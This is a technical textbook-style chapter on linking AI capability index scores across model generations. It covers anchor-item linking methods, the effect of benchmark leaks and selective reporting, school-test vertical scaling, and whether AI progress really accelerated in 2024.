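Items can also work differently for models of different generations, which matters when people use a capability index to compare successive advances. In September 2026, Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 on the ECI. An earlier edition of the index, with data up to December 2025, puts GPT-4 at 125.8 and GPT-5 at 150. On these numbers, GPT-6 Astra is 17 points above GPT-5, about 70% of the 24.2-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But the smaller gain took 13 months rather than 29, so the pace rose from about 10 points a year to about 16.

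The 70% is a ratio of gaps, so it does not change if the scale's zero or unit changes. However, all three scores should come from the same edition. In the September 2026 edition, GPT-4 is at 126.19, which raises the figure to 71%. GPT-4's wide interval in that edition would allow anything from 58% to 85%, even without counting any error in GPT-6 Astra's score. The claim also assumes that every ECI point represents the same amount of capability. If that amount rose steadily along the scale and was about twice as large near GPT-6 Astra as near GPT-4, the two steps would be equal.

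Comparing models from 2023 with models from 2026 on one scale requires benchmarks that connect the two groups and work the same way for both. Psychometricians use the term "linking" for putting scores from different tests or calibrations on one scale.

### Linking through shared items

Suppose one group of evaluators calibrates a test on the models of 2024, and another group calibrates a newer test on the models of 2026. Each calibration has its own zero and unit, so an ability of 1 on the new scale needn't equal an ability of 1 on the old one. If some items appear in both tests and their response curves haven't changed, the evaluators can use those items as anchors to find the conversion:

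old = k × new + c

The mean-sigma method chooses k and c so that the anchors' difficulties have the same mean and standard deviation after conversion:

k = (standard deviation of old difficulties) / (standard deviation of new difficulties)

c = (mean of old difficulties) − k × (mean of new difficulties)

Suppose three anchors have difficulties of 0, 1 and 2 on the old scale and −1, −0.5 and 0 on the new one. The old difficulties are twice as spread out, so k is 2. The old mean is 1 and the new mean is −0.5, so c is 1 − 2 × (−0.5) = 2. A model with an ability of 1 on the new scale therefore has an ability of 2 × 1 + 2 = 4 on the old one.

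Mean-sigma uses only the anchors' difficulties, while characteristic-curve methods use their whole response curves. The analyst tries different values of k and c, redraws the anchors' new curves on the old scale each time, and keeps the values that bring them closest to the old curves. The Haebara method compares the curves item by item, and the Stocking-Lord method compares the expected total score on all the anchors. In both methods, a difficulty that the data barely determine has little effect on the result, because two curves with different difficulties can still be close together over the range of the models' abilities.

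In a third approach, joint calibration, the analyst fits all the models and items at once and gives each shared item a single difficulty and slope, so there is no separate linking step. The ECI works this way, with whole benchmarks as the items. Joint calibration uses all the data and avoids the choice between linking methods, but it assumes that an item has the same curve for every generation.

### How one leaked answer moves a whole generation

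Now suppose the answer to the third anchor leaks onto the internet before developers train the 2026 models. The new models answer that item correctly more often than they would have without the leak, so its difficulty on the new scale is estimated at −0.5 instead of 0. We keep the rest of the new calibration the same, with the model still at 1.

The new difficulties are now −1, −0.5 and −0.5. Their mean falls to −0.67 and their standard deviation falls from 0.41 to 0.24, so k rises from 2 to 3.46 and c from 2 to 3.31. The model's ability on the old scale becomes 3.46 + 3.31, or about 6.8, although the model hasn't changed and the correct value is still 4. The leak made the anchors' difficulties appear closer together on the new scale, so mean-sigma overestimates how many old units equal one new unit.

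A leak can also make progress look smaller than it is. If the easiest anchor leaks instead and its new difficulty falls from −1 to −1.5, the anchors look more spread out. Then k is 1.31 and c is 1.87, and the same model scores 3.2, which is too low.

Characteristic-curve methods are less affected by the original leak. If the anchors all have a discrimination of 1 on the old scale and 2 on the new one, and the leak changes only the third anchor's difficulty, the Stocking-Lord method puts the model at about 4.6. This method uses the steepness of the curves, which is unchanged and shows that the unit is still about twice as long. Mean-sigma doesn't use steepness. A real leak could change the steepness too, since some developers' training data may contain the answer and others' may not.

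### Detecting drift

In psychometrics, item drift is a change in an item's parameters over time. The simplest check is to convert each anchor's new difficulty to the old scale and compare it with the old difficulty. With only three anchors, this check can show that they disagree but not which one has drifted, because a straight line can fit any two of them perfectly.

With five anchors, the leaked one is easy to spot. In the next table the true conversion is still old = 2 × new + 2, and the third anchor has leaked as before. Mean-sigma gives k = 1.92 and c = 2.19.

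| Anchor | Old difficulty | New difficulty | New difficulty converted to the old scale | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 | +0.27 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.23 | +0.23 |
| 3 (leaked) | 2 | −0.5 | 1.23 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.15 | +0.15 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 4.12 | +0.12 |

Four anchors seem to have become slightly harder and the third much easier, so the third is most likely the leaked item. If we remove it and recalculate, the other four fit the true conversion exactly. Even with the leaked item included, the model at 1 now gets 4.1 instead of 6.8, because each anchor has less influence and the leaked one is in the middle of the range.

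The check fails if every anchor drifts by the same amount. If all five new difficulties fall by 0.5, they still lie exactly on a straight line, but c becomes 3 and the model gets 5 instead of 4. We can't tell a general leak from a general improvement using the answers alone, for the same reason that we can't tell a bias on every item from a difference in ability between groups.

Private or newly written questions can also help here, if models from both generations answer them. An evaluator can rerun an old AI model on new questions as long as its developer still provides it or its weights are public, whereas school examiners can't give a new test to last decade's pupils.

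Joint calibration can hide drift because it gives each benchmark a single difficulty estimate, with no second estimate to compare it to. If newer models do better on a benchmark than its curve predicts, the fit spreads the discrepancy over the benchmark's difficulty, its slope and the models' capabilities. The analyst can check for drift by fitting the older and newer models separately and comparing the two difficulty estimates, or by looking at whether the errors on each benchmark change sign with the models' release dates.

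Changes in testing conditions can have the same effect as a leak. *Data*, another chapter of the Stanford AIMS Lab's online textbook on AI measurement, points out that models' scores on the same BigCodeBench programming problems depend on the prompt's format. Ho and colleagues say that the external results they used generally don't come from running different models with the same scaffold. If newer models tend to have better scaffolds, part of the measured progress comes from the scaffolds.

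### Sparse overlap between generations

Few models and benchmarks connect the generations directly. The next table gives some of Epoch AI's published scores on three mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K (school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (practice problems for a competition), and FrontierMath (problems up to research level). A dash means the data include no score.

| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
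|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 70% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | – | 7% | 1% |
| o1-mini (high) | – | 47% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | – | 87% | 25% |

GPT-4 and GPT-5 share only one of the three benchmarks, OTIS Mock AIME, and GPT-4's score is at the bottom of the scale. Near the floor or ceiling of a benchmark, a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in estimated capability, so a few lucky guesses could raise GPT-4's estimate a lot. Chance can even reverse the order of two models. Llama 3.1-8B scores higher than GPT-4 on this benchmark, at 3%, although its ECI is ten points lower.

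GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME are also poorly connected. Only five models in these data have scores on both, and all five score at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. A benchmark separates models well in the middle of its range, and no model is in the middle of both ranges. The distance between the two benchmarks therefore depends on the tails of the assumed curves and on any information the index's other benchmarks add.

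Most models score near zero on the newest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think this probably makes the fit overestimate how difficult those benchmarks are. If later results correct the error, capability estimates based on these benchmarks will fall, so a gap between generations measured soon after a release is likely to change.

Missing results can also mislead anyone who compares percentages. *Data* gives the example of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that keeps adding problems. Older models attempted 713 or 880 problems, while newer ones attempted all 1,055. Suppose an old model solves half of the first 713 problems, and a new model solves 60% of them but only 29% of the 342 later ones, which are harder. Both models score 50%, although the new model is better on the problems they share. A response model can correct for this, but only by linking the later problems to the earlier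 ones through models that attempted both.

### Selective reporting

Developers can also bias a link by choosing which results to publish. Suppose a new model has taken ten benchmarks, and the capability implied by each one varies around the model's true ECI with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the developer publishes only the best five results, their average will be about 3 points too high, which is nearly a fifth of a 17-point step. If the old model's developer did the same, the two errors would roughly cancel, so the comparison is biased mainly when developers' selection of results has changed between generations.

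Selective reporting can also bias estimates of a benchmark's difficulty. If developers publish a result only when their model does well, the benchmark looks easier than it is, and models tested on it independently get capability scores that are too low.

Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick results. To reduce this problem, it runs its own evaluations and collects results from independent leaderboards, which are published whatever the outcome. It also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. If so, the index understates the lead of proprietary models.

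Ho and colleagues tested for both optimisation and selective reporting. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight major developers had publicly reported a score on it. They then estimated capabilities once from the optimized-for benchmarks and once from the rest, using only benchmarks created in 2024 or later so that the two sets would be similar in difficulty. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for set, or about 11% of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences as large, with an average p-value of 0.22.

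This is mildly reassuring, but with about ten benchmarks in each set, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also averages over models, so it can't show whether the effect has grown. That matters because if every generation gained 0.12 units from optimisation, the differences between generations would be unaffected.

In another check, Ho and colleagues removed benchmarks at random 100 times and refitted the model each time. The median estimate of frontier capability growth was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64. This estimate therefore doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. But random removal can't reveal a bias that most of the newer benchmarks share, because some of them remain in nearly every sample.

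### Growth on school tests

School testing has long had the same problem. A test for eight-year-olds is too easy for twelve-year-olds, so testers give each grade its own test, with some items shared between neighbouring grades, and link the tests into one scale. They call this vertical scaling. The choice of scaling method can make children's growth seem to slow down or speed up with age.

Suppose grades 3 and 4 share one set of items and grades 4 and 5 share another. The average log-odds of success rise by 1 from grade 3 to grade 4 on the first set, and by 1.5 from grade 4 to grade 5 on the second.

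| Method | Growth from grade 3 to 4 | Growth from grade 4 to 5 | Apparent pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch model, with the same slope for every item | 1 | 1.5 | speeding up |
| Two-parameter model, which finds the second set 1.5 times as steep | 1 | 1 | steady |
| The two-parameter result, divided by the upper grade's standard deviation (1 in grade 4, 1.33 in grade 5) | 1 | 0.75 | slowing down |

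The children's answers are the same in every row. If the slopes really differ, the two-parameter model will normally fit better than the Rasch model, so the data can help us choose between the first two rows. The choice between the last two depends on whether we want to measure growth in units of ability or relative to other children of the same age.

The choice of scale can determine whether a gap between groups appears to grow. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, studied reading scores from two large American surveys. On one test's published scale, the average gap between Black and white children grew from 0.25 standard deviations in kindergarten to 0.61 in third grade. Other researchers had taken similar growth as a sign that schools help widen the gap. Bond and Lang tried other scales that kept the children's scores in the same order.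 On some the gap did not grow, and on others it grew twice as much. Bond and Lang concluded that scaling decisions probably caused all the growth up to first grade and part of the growth after it.

In one of their examples, twenty Black and twenty white children take a test with levels a to d. In each group, two children are at a and two at d. Of the rest, 14 Black children are at b and two at c, while two white children are at b and 14 at c. By the next test, half the children at each level in each group have moved up one level, so one child in each group has reached a new level, e.

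| Which steps count | Gap on the first test (standard deviations) | Gap on the second test |
|---|---|---|
| All steps equally | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Only the step from b to c | 1.2 | 0.65 |
| Only the step from c to d | 0 | 0.65 |

The scales in the last two rows are extreme, but scales very close to them keep all the levels in order. Depending on the scale, the gap shrinks slightly, shrinks by almost half, or grows from zero.

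Bond and Lang found that the size of the gap at a single time depended much less on the choice of scale than its growth did. In third grade, the gap was between 0.5 and 0.7 standard deviations on all the scales they considered plausible, while the change since kindergarten could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6. The same is probably true for AI. Whether GPT-5 is far ahead of GPT-4 hardly depends on the scale, but whether progress has sped up does, because it involves comparing gains on different parts of the scale.

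Bond and Lang also suggest tying test scores to an outcome that people care about. In *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test Score Gap in Grades K-7*, they replaced each score with the average amount of education that children with that score eventually completed. On this scale, the gap between Black and white children at first seemed to grow rapidly, but it was roughly constant after they corrected for measurement error in the tests. So even a scale with a meaningful unit can give the wrong trend if the tests are noisier at some ages than at others.

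### The reported acceleration of 2024

The most important claim of this kind about AI is that progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines, joined at a breakpoint, to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record on the ECI between December 2021 and December 2025. The best-fitting breakpoint was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, which is 1.85 times as fast. The 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 for this factor and March 2023 to August 2024 for the breakpoint.

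Two lines fitted better than one even after a penalty for the extra parameters, with an AIC of 43.6 compared with 48.8. When Epoch AI resampled the record-setting models, two lines had the better AIC 90% of the time. The comparison didn't include smooth exponential growth, so it is stronger evidence that progress sped up than that the change was abrupt.

The intervals also leave out an important source of error. Epoch AI calculated them by resampling the scores and refitting the two lines. This shows how much the result depends on which models are in the data, but not how much it depends on the curves and slopes that connect old benchmarks to new ones.

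Ho and colleagues had found a similar break with their own estimates. Growth after it was 1.95 times as fast, just short of the doubling that their rule required for a detection. They also tried their method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, and it detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a detection should therefore raise a prior probability of 50% to only about 72%.

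The strongest support comes from other measures. METR's time horizons, which use a different set of tasks, also show an acceleration in 2024, though Epoch AI puts it at 40% and dates it to October. The essay *METR time horizons now 10x year* finds that recent horizons double about every 3.5 months, twice as fast as the original trend, and uses the ECI to check that this isn't specific to METR's tasks.

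Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of trend on four measures, judging each by how well it predicted the next six months of data.

| Measure | Did progress speed up? |
|---|---|
| ECI | yes |
| Logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon | yes |
| Index built from individual questions on several mathematics benchmarks | yes |
| Index built from WeirdML V2 | no sign of it |

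On the first three measures, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. This suggests a plausible cause for the acceleration, since developers began in 2024 to release reasoning models and rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for correct answers.

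Epoch AI warns that the three measures consist mostly of mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, so progress in other fields may not have sped up. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML V2 shows no break because it gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't trained for. The WeirdML V2 data also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a real break could have gone unnoticed.

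### Faster progress or steeper benchmarks

Sceptics reply that the ECI and METR's tasks may share a measurement flaw. Both combine older, easier tests with newer, harder ones, and models moved from the older tests to the newer ones at about the time of the supposed acceleration.

The next table shows how such a join can create an acceleration. Five models are released a year apart. The first three were tested on old benchmarks, which have a slope of 1, and the last three on new benchmarks, whose slope the analyst has to estimate.

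| Model | Log-odds on old benchmarks | Log-odds on new benchmarks | Capability if the new slope is 1 | Capability if the new slope is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | – | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | – | 2 | 6 | 4 |

If the new benchmarks have a slope of 1, the rate of progress doubles after model 3. If they have a slope of 2, progress is steady and the new benchmarks separate models more sharply. Both slopes fit every score in the table, because only model 3 connects the two sets of benchmarks and one model isn't enough to determine a slope.

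A second connecting model would settle the question in principle. If model 2 took the new benchmarks, it should score 4.7% with a slope of 1 and 1.8% with a slope of 2. If model 4 took the old ones, it should score 98.2% with a slope of 1 and 95.3% with a slope of 2. But on a test of 50 questions, the first pair of predictions differs by only one or two correct answers, and a few wrong answer keys could hide the difference between the second pair. The real index has many more connecting results than this example, but a lot of them also lie near 0% or 100%.

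As the sceptics expect, benchmarks in the ECI released from 2024 onwards are steeper than older ones, on average by a factor of about 1.5. The two-parameter model corrects for differences in slope, so the acceleration is exaggerated only if the fit underestimates how steep the newer benchmarks are. There is some sign of this, since the ratio rises to about 2 without the penalty that pulls slopes towards zero. If that difference carried over fully to the unit at the top of the scale, the acceleration would fall from 1.85-fold to about 1.4-fold. This calculation is rough, because removing the penalty also changes the other estimates, but it suggests that underestimated slopes could account for part of the acceleration, though probably not all of it.

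A change in what benchmarks measure can also affect the measured pace of progress. Many newer benchmarks test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Suppose general ability rises by one unit a year throughout, and from 2024 a separate reasoning ability also rises by one unit a year. Old benchmarks draw only on general ability, while new ones draw equally on both. Log-odds on the new benchmarks then rise by two units a year, and an index that relies on them for recent models shows the rate of progress doubling. The models really have improved at reasoning, so this isn't simply an error. But an index built from the old kind of benchmark, with enough difficult questions to avoid a ceiling, would show no change of pace.

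METR's task set also combines two kinds of task. About a quarter are very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer projects. The share of tasks solved rises faster after models pass about 25%, which is roughly where they have solved all the short tasks. Longer tasks may separate models more sharply because they require many steps in a row. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a chain of ten steps rises from 35% to 60%. In log-odds, the gain on the chain is about 1.4 times the gain on a single step. Steady improvement could therefore raise METR's results slowly at first and faster later.

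If both scales have such a join, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The WeirdML V2 result also fits this account, because WeirdML V2 is a single benchmark with no join. The mathematics index is harder for sceptics to explain this way, since Epoch AI fitted it to individual questions and gave each its own slope. But only one of its main benchmarks, MATH Level 5, dates from before 2024, and that benchmark separates models less sharply than the later ones.

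The gap between reasoning models and others is evidence against the simplest version of the sceptics' argument, that points at the top of the scale are too small. If they were, every model that reached that range would seem to improve faster, whether or not it was a reasoning model. Epoch AI's separate trends suggest that reasoning models did improve faster on these benchmarks. The gap isn't evidence against the second version, that the newer benchmarks favour reasoning, because the same gap would appear if that were true.

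The case for fitting two lines also depends heavily on one year of slow growth. In the edition of the index that Epoch AI used for the fit, the record rose by only 1.5 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, then by 22.8 points up to GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4 may have been unusually far ahead, so that other developers needed a year to catch up. But its score in that edition has an interval from 114.6 to 132.7, and it falls in a range where GSM8K was nearly saturated and OTIS Mock AIME was still almost impossible. If GPT-4's true score was 120, the record rose more during that year, and a straight line would fit it better.

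### Experiments that could settle the dispute

The most direct test would be to run old and new models on the same items, ranging in difficulty from the level of GPT-3.5 to that of the current frontier. The items should be similar in subject and format at every difficulty, so that harder items don't also require a different skill. Evaluators should write new items, keep them private, and give every model the same scaffold and number of attempts.

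An analyst could use such data to estimate each item's slope from models from before and after April 2024. If the break remained when the index used only these items, a faulty join would no longer be a good explanation. If it disappeared, the published acceleration probably came from the change of benchmarks. A second set of wide-range items in a field where answers are hard to check automatically, such as legal advice, would show whether the acceleration extends beyond mathematics and programming.

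An analyst could also use existing results to check whether the break occurs at a particular date or at a particular score. Developers that were a year behind the frontier reached the join between benchmarks a year later. If their progress also seems to speed up as they pass that score, the scale is a likely cause. If it speeds up in 2024 whatever their score, a change in how developers trained models is more likely. The test would be clearest for models without reasoning training, because developers that were behind may also have adopted that training late, and then both explanations would predict a late break.

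The analyst could also refit the index without the penalty on slopes, with other response curves, and separately on benchmarks from before and after 2024, recalculating the ratio of the two growth rates each time. These refits would also give a range for the step from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra as a share of the step before it.
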